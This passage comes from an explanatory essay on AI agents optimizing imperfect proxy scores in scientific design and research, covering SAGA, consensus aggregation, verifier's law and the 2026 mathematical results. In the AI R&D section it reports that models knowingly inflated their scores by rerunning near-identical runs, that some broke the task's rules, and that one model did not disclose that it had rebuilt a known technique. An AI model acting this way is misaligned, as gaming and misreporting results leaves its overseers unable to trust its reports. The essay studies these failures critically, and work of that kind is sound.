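where all three terms are quick estimates and λ and γ are weights. The agent places one block at a time and gets this reward at the end. When the team put finished floorplans through the slower software, they reported results as good as or better than those of human experts, after less than six hours of work. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

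In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt a reinforcement learning method for macro placement in chip design. In their tests, simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often got better proxy scores than the method did, and a commercial program often produced better final layouts. They also found that the proxy score was a poor guide to the quality of the final layout.

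Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this test was unfair because Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the agent on other chips, had used much less computing power and had tested older chip technology. Google, meanwhile, had manufactured several generations of chips with the agent's layouts.

The complaints about training reasonably address the comparison with simulated annealing, but not the objection to the proxy, because more training only makes the agent better at optimizing the proxy. The age of the chip technology could matter to that objection if the proxy is a better guide on modern chips. The manufactured chips show that the layouts were good enough to use, but outsiders can't test whether other methods would have done better because Google's designs are confidential.

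### Reducing the error, and what it costs

One remedy is to penalize uncertainty. Suppose one design scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25. If true quality has a variance of 1, their expected qualities are 4/2 = 2 and 3/1.25 = 2.4, so the lower-scoring design is the better choice. When every candidate has the same error variance, this correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change which design ranks first.

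The penalty also lowers the scores of unfamiliar designs, some of which may be the most worth finding. It depends on an estimate of the uncertainty, and when a surrogate's prediction for an unfamiliar design is wrong, its uncertainty estimate may well be wrong too.

Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, reduces the error itself. With four models whose errors are independent, the best of 1,000 candidates in the earlier example has a true quality of 2.9 instead of 2.3. If the models share half of their error variance, it is only 2.5, and even an unlimited number of models can't raise it above about 2.6.

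The gains from combining predictors can be modest because the predictors may make the same mistakes. On 3,532 previously tested protein designs, Shanehsazzadeh's ensemble of three predictors had an average precision of 0.66, against 0.62 for the best one alone. Two of the three are versions of the same program, so they probably share many mistakes. Each extra predictor also adds to the computation needed to score every candidate. Prein and colleagues combined two models whose weaknesses differ more clearly, one based on composition and the other on structure. Even so, the share of selected compounds that chemists had made rose only from 74% with the better model to 76% with both.

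The agent can also stay close to designs for which there are data. LoPrete and Jeremić do this by limiting the number of rounds in which their search can improve a protein against the trained model, though they say the right limit has to be found by experiment. In the straight-line surrogate example, limiting the part's thickness to at most 4 gives a quality of 24, close to the best possible 25. But if the best thickness had been 8, the limit would have ruled it out. Most of the materials that Prein and colleagues made have the same structure as known compounds, so cautious selection may find few really new materials.

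A held-out evaluator is a second scoring method that the agent can't use during its search. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, the winner that scored 4.6 will score about 2.3 on average, its true quality. After the protein campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs with seven predictors that were not used in the ranking score. Their average precision was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the three predictors that were used. Part of this advantage may come from using seven predictors instead of three.

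Holding out an evaluator means the agent has to search without the information that evaluator would provide. The protection also weakens as a team uses the held-out score to choose among designs. A team that runs 100 searches and keeps the design with the best held-out score has started selecting for the held-out evaluator's errors as well.

Laboratory tests are the most direct remedy, and a few can recover much of what an imperfect score loses. If a team accurately tests the ten highest-scoring designs out of 1,000 and keeps the best, that design's true quality averages about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for simply taking the top-scoring design and 3.2 if the score were perfect. In the protein campaigns, testing only the first design on each list would have found binders for 12 of the 14 targets that yielded any, and testing the first five would have found them for 13.

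These tests take time and money. If a team tests only top-scoring designs, it also learns little about good designs that the proxy wrongly rejects. To find those, it has to test some candidates that will probably fail. LoPrete and Jeremić point out that even designs that exploit a model's errors can provide useful data once they are measured.

Physical tests can have loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The search scored real circuits, so there was no simulator to exploit. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but it had become a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The test sampled its output for two thousandths of a second, during which the signal was steady enough to pass. With an oscilloscope, Bird and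 Layzell saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly.

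## Objectives that are revised during the search

When Krenn and colleagues noticed that some of their gravitational-wave detector designs relied on very short gaps between mirrors, they raised the minimum length and optimized again. Designers often change a score this way, after looking at the designs it produces and noticing something they forgot to ask for.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that finding the right objective is itself a search that agents should carry out. In chemistry, biology and materials science, most scores are imperfect proxies, and their faults often show up only in designs that score well because of them, so scientists seldom know the right objective at the start. They also can't try every possible objective. If a scientist has ten criteria and can ignore each one or give it a weight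 of 1, 2 or 3, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

Most search agents can't change how their candidates are scored. AlphaEvolve uses the evaluator the user supplies. *EvoX* (2026) revises its search strategy during a run, and in *AgentDiscover* (2026) a coding agent decides which earlier candidates to revisit, but both keep the evaluator fixed. A fixed evaluator is sensible for a kissing number problem, where the score is the goal. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on agents for cosmology, distinguishes closed tasks of this kind from open-ended work with only partly specified goals. Revising the objectives makes sense mainly for open-ended work.

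### SAGA's two loops

Du and colleagues' system, SAGA, starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as designing antibiotics that are effective and safe. The user can add background information and some initial objectives. Language-model agents then repeat four steps, usually for about three rounds:

1. A planner compares the results so far with the goal and proposes a list of objectives, with weights if necessary.
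2. An implementer looks up suitable methods on the web, writes a program to compute each new objective and tests it. If it finds no reliable way to compute one, the planner has to revise the list.
3. An optimizer searches for designs that score well. It can use any method, such as a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning.
4. An analyzer examines the scores and individual designs, reports problems and decides whether to stop.

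The optimizer's search is the inner loop, and the four steps together form the outer loop. The system can run with three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists can edit both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report. In autopilot mode, the agents do everything.

The antibiotic search began with five objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, similarity to compounds that chemists can buy, and the absence of structures typical of known antibiotics. SAGA multiplied the scores instead of adding them, so that a high score couldn't make up for a very low one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

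After one round on autopilot, the analyzer found that molecules with higher predicted activity tended to be less like typical drugs. It also found that 80% of the most active molecules contained a primary amine and 40% a morpholine ring, both of which the body can break down quickly. The planner responded with a stability score that starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary amine and 0.12 for each morpholine ring, with similar deductions for other groups. A molecule with two primary amines and one morpholine ring scores 0.58.

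A chemist might have revised the score in the same way, but the new score is also an imperfect proxy. In 2017, a team led by Paul Hergenrother reported that primary amines help many compounds accumulate inside *E. coli*. Penalizing primary amines could therefore remove some of the best candidates.

### Laboratory results

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, had only computed results, but a later version adds laboratory tests. Two companies synthesized 28 antibiotic candidates, and the team tested them on *E. coli* together with a helper compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane leaky. Four strongly inhibited growth, and one of them also showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose.

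That one compound is a promising start. But the outer membrane is a major reason such bacteria are hard to treat, so activity with a helper doesn't show that the compound would work alone.

The tested compounds were also only similar to the ones SAGA had designed. The team looked for close matches that the companies could supply, recomputed their scores, and had a human expert choose among those that passed. One batch came entirely from co-pilot runs, in which scientists had helped to set the objectives. Both SAGA and the chemists therefore contributed to the four hits. Nobody tested compounds from a search with fixed objectives, so there is no baseline for judging from the hit rate of 4 in 28 whether revising the objectives helped.

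SAGA also designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. The team tested 24, and three bound to PD-L1, with dissociation constants of 300, 390 and 395 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration of PD-L1 at which half of the nanobodies are bound, so lower values mean tighter binding. Antibody drugs typically bind more than a hundred times as tightly, but chemists can often make a weak binder bind more tightly.

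People influenced these objectives too. In the co-pilot runs, a person asked for a helix in one of the binding loops, and later for direct contact between that loop and the target. In the semi-pilot runs, the person first said that the predicted structures looked unreliable, and SAGA proposed allowing a helix. After the next round, the person asked for more contact with the target, and SAGA added an objective that rewarded contact between the same binding loop and the target.

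Du and colleagues report that SAGA's combined score separated the binders from the non-binders with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a score unrelated to binding would do this well only about 3% of the time. None of the individual measures had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence because there were only three binders, so one more success or failure could change the result. It also doesn't show that the combined score is better than its parts, since p-values just below and just above 0.05 can reflect almost the same performance.

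### Compared with fixed objectives

The comparison with fixed objectives uses computed scores only. In most tasks, the baseline is SAGA-Opt, which is SAGA's optimizer without the outer loop that revises the objectives. In the table, the baseline is AlphaEvolve for the antibiotic task and a reinforcement learning agent for the chemical plant task.

| Task | Fixed objectives | Fault in the resulting designs | Added by SAGA |
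|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Activity, safety, novelty | Unrealistically large molecules | Similarity to typical drugs |
| Magnets without rare earths | Magnetic strength, secure supply of elements | Unstable crystals that lose their magnetism too easily when heated | Stability, resistance to demagnetization |
| DNA that switches on genes in liver cells | High activity in liver cells, low in two other types | Some activity in the wrong cells | A direct score for the difference, liver-specific patterns |
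| Chemical separation plant | Purity of the product | Equipment that has no effect on purity | Building cost, amount of material in circulation |

In each case, SAGA's designs did better on the neglected qualities, but the fixed searches were limited to short lists of objectives, while SAGA's planner could read the full brief. For superhard cutting materials, for example, the brief asked for hardness, stiffness, suitable brittleness and stability, but the initial objectives were two measures of stiffness. On autopilot, SAGA added standard measures of the other three qualities. It was then optimizing approximations of all five quantities that Du and colleagues used to grade the results.

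A materials scientist could have written that list before the search began. Turning a brief into computable scores is useful, but it is easier than discovering an objective that nobody could have known at the start.

The antibiotic runs suggest that much of SAGA's benefit came from this kind of translation. All three levels of human involvement gave similar results, probably because they led to similar objectives. The objectives that SAGA added after the first round did little to raise the share of molecules that passed the final computed tests. But those tests had no separate measure of how quickly the body breaks a molecule down, so they could have missed a benefit from the new stability score.

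A fairer comparison would give a fixed search SAGA's final list of objectives from the start. Du and colleagues did something close to this on the DNA task when they gave SAGA's objectives to TextGrad, a simpler optimizer based on a language model, which then improved on several measures. So a good list seems to help even without an outer loop, although SAGA's outer loop had produced this one.

### Combining many objectives

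In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) worry that a system which replaces one objective with another still depends entirely on the current one. Their system keeps many objectives and combines them into a single ranking, a method they call consensus aggregation.

They tested it on 3-SAT, a logic problem with N variables that can each be true or false. Each problem has a list of conditions, and the task is to satisfy all of them. A condition names three variables and gives a value for each. It is satisfied if at least one of the three has the given value. The test problems had 4.3 conditions per variable, and the program that generated them chose a hidden solution first, so every problem had at least one solution.

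The agents had to improve a solver that simulates a physical system whose resting states are solutions. The solver needs to be fast on large problems. Tests on small problems take less computation, but they can favor the wrong solver. Suppose that, for a problem with N variables, one solver needs N² steps and another needs 1,000 × 2^(N/100). With 400 variables, the second is ten times as fast, taking 16,000 steps against 160,000. With 1,600 variables, it takes about 26 times as many steps as the first.

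The original search produced 414 solvers and used 42 objectives, one written by a person and the rest by a language model. The early objectives extrapolated from small problems to large ones. Later ones mainly rewarded solvers for the largest problem size they could actually handle.

To combine the objectives, the system first measures how far each pair agrees. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of designs that two objectives put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Objective i then gets a weight proportional to

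$$\max(\tilde{\tau}_i,\,0)\cdot 0.9^{\,a_i}$$

where τ̃ᵢ is the median of its correlations with the other objectives and aᵢ is its age in rounds. The system scales the weights so that they add up to 1. An objective with a negative median gets no weight.

Take four objectives, A to D, that rank four designs, and ignore age for now:

| Objective | Ranks of designs 1 to 4 | Correlations with the other objectives | Median | Weight |
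|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67, 0.67, −1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.67, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| C | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.67, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| D | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1, −0.67, −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

A and B agree on five of the six pairs of designs and disagree on one, so their correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The positive medians add up to 1.33, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted average ranks of the four designs are 1.25, 2, 2.75 and 4, so design 1 ranks first. If A were ten rounds older than the others, its influence would fall to 35% of its original value, and the weights of A, B and C would become 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37.

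This method can filter out an objective that disagrees with the others, even when that objective is right. If D were the only objective that tested large problems, the system would ignore the best evidence it had. The result also depends on how many similar objectives the language model writes. If the model added three more that ranked the designs exactly as D does, these four would outnumber the other three and take all the weight, and the ranking would reverse without any new evidence about the designs.

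Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proxies that agree may share an error, and that their method can't distinguish an informative majority from an "echo chamber". A meta-agent therefore reviews the objectives after every 20 designs and can raise or lower their weights in light of the research goal. In the original search, a group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the weight before the meta-agent's last effective adjustments and 90% after them. The increase may be justified, since the meta-agent was favouring performance on large problems, but it made the ranking rely on a less diverse set of objectives. Adding more objectives of the same kind gives little protection against a shared error, as with an ensemble of models that share part of their error.

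### Testing the consensus

On problems with 1,810 variables, the leading solver from the original search needed about 125,000 steps, while the solver that the search started from needed 3.1 million, even after tuning. With 2,560 variables, the leading solver needed about 655,000 steps, while the tuned starting solver had solved fewer than half of its problems after 25 million.

To find out how much of this was due to consensus aggregation, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of search with different objectives. They measured each search by its reach, the largest tested size at which a solver could solve more than half of 100 problems within a set number of steps. Every search started with a reach of 453.

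| Objective | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Fixed, written by an expert, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Fixed, written by an expert, run 2 | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Fixed, share of problems solved at size 320 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Fixed, written by a language model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
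| Fixed, average of logarithms, run 1 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Fixed, average of logarithms, run 2 | 453 | 453 | 57 |

Among the four long searches, the expert's fixed objective produced both the best result and the worst. Each tested size is about 1.4 times the previous one, and on that scale the consensus result is exactly halfway between those two results. One consensus run and two runs with the expert's objective are far too few to show which approach is better on average. Consensus might give more predictable results, but only repeated runs could show that. The original search reached 1,810, but it had combined work from several separate searches, so it doesn't count as a repeat.

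The expert's objective extrapolated from smaller problems to 2,000 variables, an approach the later objectives moved away from. By the end of the original search, the meta-agent had set the objective's multiplier to zero, though too late to affect any design. But in the first fixed run, this objective led to the solver that took the fewest steps of any tested at 2,560 variables. The meta-agent may have been wrong to dismiss it, or the run may have been lucky.

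The weaker fixed objectives show how a bad choice can stop a search. Once a solver handles size 320 reliably, the share of problems solved at that size can't distinguish it from a better one. The average of logarithms could favour solvers with a low reach. But Zhang and colleagues chose these objectives because earlier results had exposed such faults, so their failure is weak evidence of how a sensible person's choice would perform. Over the first 56 designs, the fixed objective written by a language model did as well as full consensus.

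The consensus search also had help from people. Its agents could see the expert's objective and the schedule of tests, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would have done with only the written goal.

### Moving the problem up a level

Someone still has to decide whether a revised objective is better than the old one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the objective against a "meta-objective" would move the problem of specifying it, and the opportunity for gaming, up one level. They use a collection of objectives partly to avoid this, but their system still has a top level, made up of a written goal, a fixed schedule of tests and a meta-agent that interprets the goal. SAGA likewise gives its planner and analyzer the same written goal in every round.

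At that level, much depends on a language model's judgement. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a similar system for grading written answers. One step produces poor answers that score well, and the next revises the grading criteria to catch them. The revised criteria were better, but an AI judge has to confirm each fault, so the judge's errors can end up in the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the criteria alongside the model that answers. It warns that joint training may amplify biases the two models share, especially if both started as the same model.

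Still, the problem can be easier at the higher level. Few people would think to specify a minimum thickness for a beam, but anyone who saw a design thinner than kitchen foil would see the need for one. The outer loop also has less opportunity to select for errors. SAGA's antibiotic search could score up to 10,000 molecules, while its outer loop tried only a few sets of objectives. In the earlier example where half of a winner's lead is error, the best of 10,000 candidates is overrated by 2.7 on average, and the best of three by only 0.6. This advantage would shrink if the outer loop ran for hundreds of rounds.

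An agent that can revise its objective may make its task easier. Chen and colleagues prevented this in Lean by freezing the theorem before the proof began. A design agent's score is only a proxy, so there are good reasons to allow revisions to it. But once the score is revised, results from different rounds aren't comparable, and progress has to be measured by a standard that the agent can't revise.

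Du and colleagues evaluated the results with computed measures that they kept out of the search. For antibiotics, they used eleven, with passing thresholds set by chemists. These measures were not fully independent of the search, because the activity and toxicity measures came from the same kinds of predictor as the initial objectives, and all three modes of SAGA adopted one of the drug-likeness measures in the first round. The laboratory tests were a much better independent check, but they did not include a comparison with fixed objectives.

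Zhang and colleagues chose reach by hand and also counted steps on new problems generated after the search. Reach is close to what they wanted, and it doesn't rely on extrapolation. But the later objectives in the original search rewarded reach directly, so reach can't be used to detect any fault those objectives all share.

A different set of problems revealed a weakness in the leading solver. The written goal was a solver for hard, large 3-SAT problems in general, but every problem in the search had been built around a hidden solution. Zhang and colleagues also tried the solver on ordinary random problems that were known to be solvable. On hard ones with 640 variables, it needed 74% more steps than the tuned original, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 problems. On easier ones with 2,560 variables, it needed 69% fewer. All 42 objectives scored solvers on problems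 with hidden solutions, so no combination of them could have exposed this weakness.

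## Which scientific problems can be attacked this way

Agents have proved theorems, packed circles and shaped antennas because a program could evaluate their attempts fairly reliably and with little computation. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this pattern into a rule. Wei starts from the fact that checking a solution can take much less or much more work than producing it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Someone can propose a new diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

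According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many checks can run at the same time.
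4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The table gives a rough judgement of how six kinds of scientific problem meet these conditions.

| Problem | Agreed answer | Fast | At scale | Low noise | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated theorem, checked in Lean | yes | usually | yes | yes | no |
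| A numerical construction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A device with a trusted simulator | mostly | seconds to hours | yes | fairly | yes |
| A molecule with a laboratory test | yes, for that test | days or weeks | hundreds at a time | fairly | yes |
| A medicine | mostly | years | no | no | partly |
| A new theory | often not for decades | no | no | no | hardly |

Running many tests at once can't fully make up for slow results. In a year, one computer can run a three-second circuit simulation about 10 million times, one after another, or a four-minute simulation of an electromagnetic field about 130,000 times. A laboratory that tests molecules in weekly batches of 1,000 produces 52,000 results a year, but an agent can use those results to revise its designs only 52 times.

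Theorems fail the fifth condition, yet AI has had its greatest successes in proving them. Wei notes that averaging yes-or-no verdicts over many examples produces a graded score. A model that proves 3 of 32 theorems scores 9%, which is useful for grading the model but doesn't help with a single theorem that every attempt fails to prove.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei observes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The word "solvable" also makes the second half of the law difficult to refute, because anyone can claim that a problem AI hasn't solved is unsolvable.

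### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Famous open problems are a better test than benchmarks because mathematicians chose them long before anyone thought of giving them to a machine. Three were resolved within about ten weeks. In September, OpenAI's agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the equations can break down even without an outside force. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check the proof of each result.

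The Riemann proof shows that computers can now check a proof far faster than a person can read it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after one day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

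Three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had tried the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and failed. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude instead improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on this line, and that a Lean version of the result passed the comparator check.

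That share can measure progress, but an agent could raise the bound to 100% without proving the hypothesis. There are infinitely many zeros, so a share of 100% would still leave room for exceptions. (In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, because perfect squares become rarer and rarer as the numbers grow.)

These results strongly support the claim that AI can solve very hard problems when a reliable check is available, but they are weaker evidence that the check is why it succeeds. Human guidance also played a large part, at least in the Riemann case. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. There is also a selection effect, because if an AI system had produced an equally important idea in biology on 20 November,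 nobody could have certified it by the 21st.

### When the score is slow and noisy

Inventing a new way to train AI models is an in-between case. A computer can score the method, but each score requires a whole training run and varies by chance, and no program can reliably check whether the idea is new.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

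On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the method slowing down training and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs and reported good results from them, although their working shows they knew this would inflate their scores.

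When scores are noisy, reporting the best of several runs makes a useless method look better than it is. A search over designs similarly favours those whose errors happen to raise their scores. If the score is exact, repeating a run gains nothing.

The human technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, though its output didn't disclose this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. So the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as having them. An idea is hard to carry out when each test takes substantial resources and a disappointing result may be due to chance.

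A clearer score doesn't guarantee originality either. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on an AI research task with a clear feedback loop and found large differences in how well the models chose and interpreted experiments. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones. Recombining known ideas is often the easiest way to improve a score.

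### When only an expert can judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's input data have changed. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

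The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, and they reviewed the literature well. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the original researchers had started with. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and both reviewers rejected them. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model use.

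The agents could ask for reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had evidence that the papers were not good enough but couldn't work out how to fix them.

The agents went wrong in opposite directions in the two studies. They exaggerated when their goal was to raise a number, but when they had to satisfy a critic, they retreated to claims so modest that there was little left to criticize. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

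The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but stronger models have come out since. A paper can improve a lot and still be rejected, so the numerical scores are worth keeping for comparison with later models.

There is also evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's help with research. This is compatible with the two failures, because much of AI research consists of tasks with a clear test, such as making code run faster, and people can hand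 those to agents while still choosing the questions themselves.

### A test that takes years

Medicine has a test that nearly everyone accepts, the randomized trial, but it is slow. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 trials are large and normally come before approval. The lead investigator expects rentosertib's approval to take three to four years if things go well.

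Faster computers wouldn't shorten this much, because the patients' disease progresses at its own pace. Patients also differ from one another, so a trial needs many of them. If an outcome varies between patients with a standard deviation of σ and the drug improves it by δ, a common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation, that is 400 patients with the drug and 400 without. Telling apart two drugs whose effects differ by a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,600 patients each.

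An agent can't learn by trial and error from results like these. It can design the molecule using computed scores and laboratory tests as proxies, but then it has to wait for the actual result. Any systematic fault in the proxies will affect a whole generation of candidates before the first trial reveals it.

### Theories that lose at first

A trial at least ends with an answer. Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, argues that for the most important scientific ideas there is often no timely verdict at all. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

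An agent rewarded for predicting the positions of the planets would have kept Ptolemy's earth-centred model in 1543, because the sun-centred model Copernicus published that year was less accurate and no simpler. If the earth moves, nearby stars should also appear to shift over the year, an effect called parallax, but nobody measured it until 1838.

A sensible rule can work on one problem and fail on a similar one. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, turning 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, or one extra degree in about 8,400 years. Astronomers again proposed a hidden planet, but none existed. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

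Data can also count against a theory that is largely right. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, which strengthened the case against him. Almost a century later, chemists realized that chlorine is a mixture. About three quarters of its atoms weigh close to 35 and one quarter close to 37, which average to 35.5. Prout's followers had kept his idea alive despite the evidence, and Patel concludes that a community of AI scientists would also need members who stubbornly pursue different research programmes for decades.

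This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will be especially good at science because science is testable. But it applies mainly to large changes of theory, and most scientific work doesn't involve those. Observations settled Le Verrier's claim about Neptune quickly and clearly, even though they did not do the same for Newton's theory as a whole.

A model may not need training on theories to get better at them. It can learn from problems whose answers can be checked quickly, then apply those skills to theories. General language models already do this to some extent, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed hypotheses much like the experts' own. But those agents lacked the judgement to know when a failed experiment was a reason to give up. Prout's followers needed that judgement, and so did the astronomers who looked for a hidden planet to explain Mercury's orbit. We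 don't yet know how far it carries over from easier problems.

### Is checking really easier than solving?

Another objection is that the law assumes checking is easier than producing, which is not always true. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Likewise, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who receives only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors.

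One answer is to require evidence along with the result. Whoever multiplied the primes can also supply them, and one multiplication is then enough to check the result. Whoever wrote the program can supply a proof that it stops. If the proof is too obscure to follow, the person who asked for it can request a clearer one. Lean relies on the same arrangement. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, but Lean can mechanically check a formal proof that an agent supplies.

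The objection still applies where no such certificate exists. One reproducible attack is enough to show that software is insecure, but showing that it is secure requires ruling out every attack. A second AI system can look for faults, and checking each fault it reports is much easier than finding it. But fixing the reported faults doesn't show that none are left. The difficulty is greatest when whoever made the software was also looking for ways to fool the checker, which is roughly what an optimizer does when its score is imperfect.

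No short document could settle many scientific claims, such as "this drug is safe for everyone" or "this alloy will never crack in service". These claims cover cases that nobody has tested. A theorem can also cover infinitely many cases, but its proof deals with all of them at once.

Proofs in ordinary language fall in between. Torres recounts that on the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Other people can check each reported problem individually, but if the readers had found none, it would have been much less clear what to conclude.

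### Which theorems are worth proving

A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, whether the theorem is 1 + 1 = 2 or the Riemann hypothesis, so the theorems that matter have to be identified some other way. Mathematicians had done this long in advance for the results of autumn 2026. The Riemann hypothesis matters because of what generations of people found it would explain.

Automating the choice of problems would require a score for importance, and the obvious scores are easy to inflate. An agent rewarded for the number of later theorems that use its result could prove hundreds of trivial corollaries, and one rewarded for surprising a language model could learn what surprises that model. Lists of problems chosen by people avoid this, but agents are now working through such lists quickly, and somebody has to write new ones.

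The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that AI companies are promoting a value system that puts technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It also says that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct, but this objection is weak because several independent checkers have accepted the proof. The complaint about understanding is better founded. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand but thinks extracting its ideas will take years.

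Part of a theorem's value doesn't depend on understanding its proof. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those now hold without that assumption. After the 3-SAT result, however, computer scientists can no longer rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they had assumed to show that various other problems are hard. People also wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they hoped for new methods, which are hard to learn from 17 million lines of Lean.

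### Larger libraries and faster laboratories

A problem's place in the table can change. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking much easier. With an answer key, a mathematics problem can be marked by comparing answers, and a good set of tests similarly makes a program easier to check.

Formal libraries are the clearest example. People could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day partly because Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of it. Each new definition in a library lets a checker verify proofs of more theorems.

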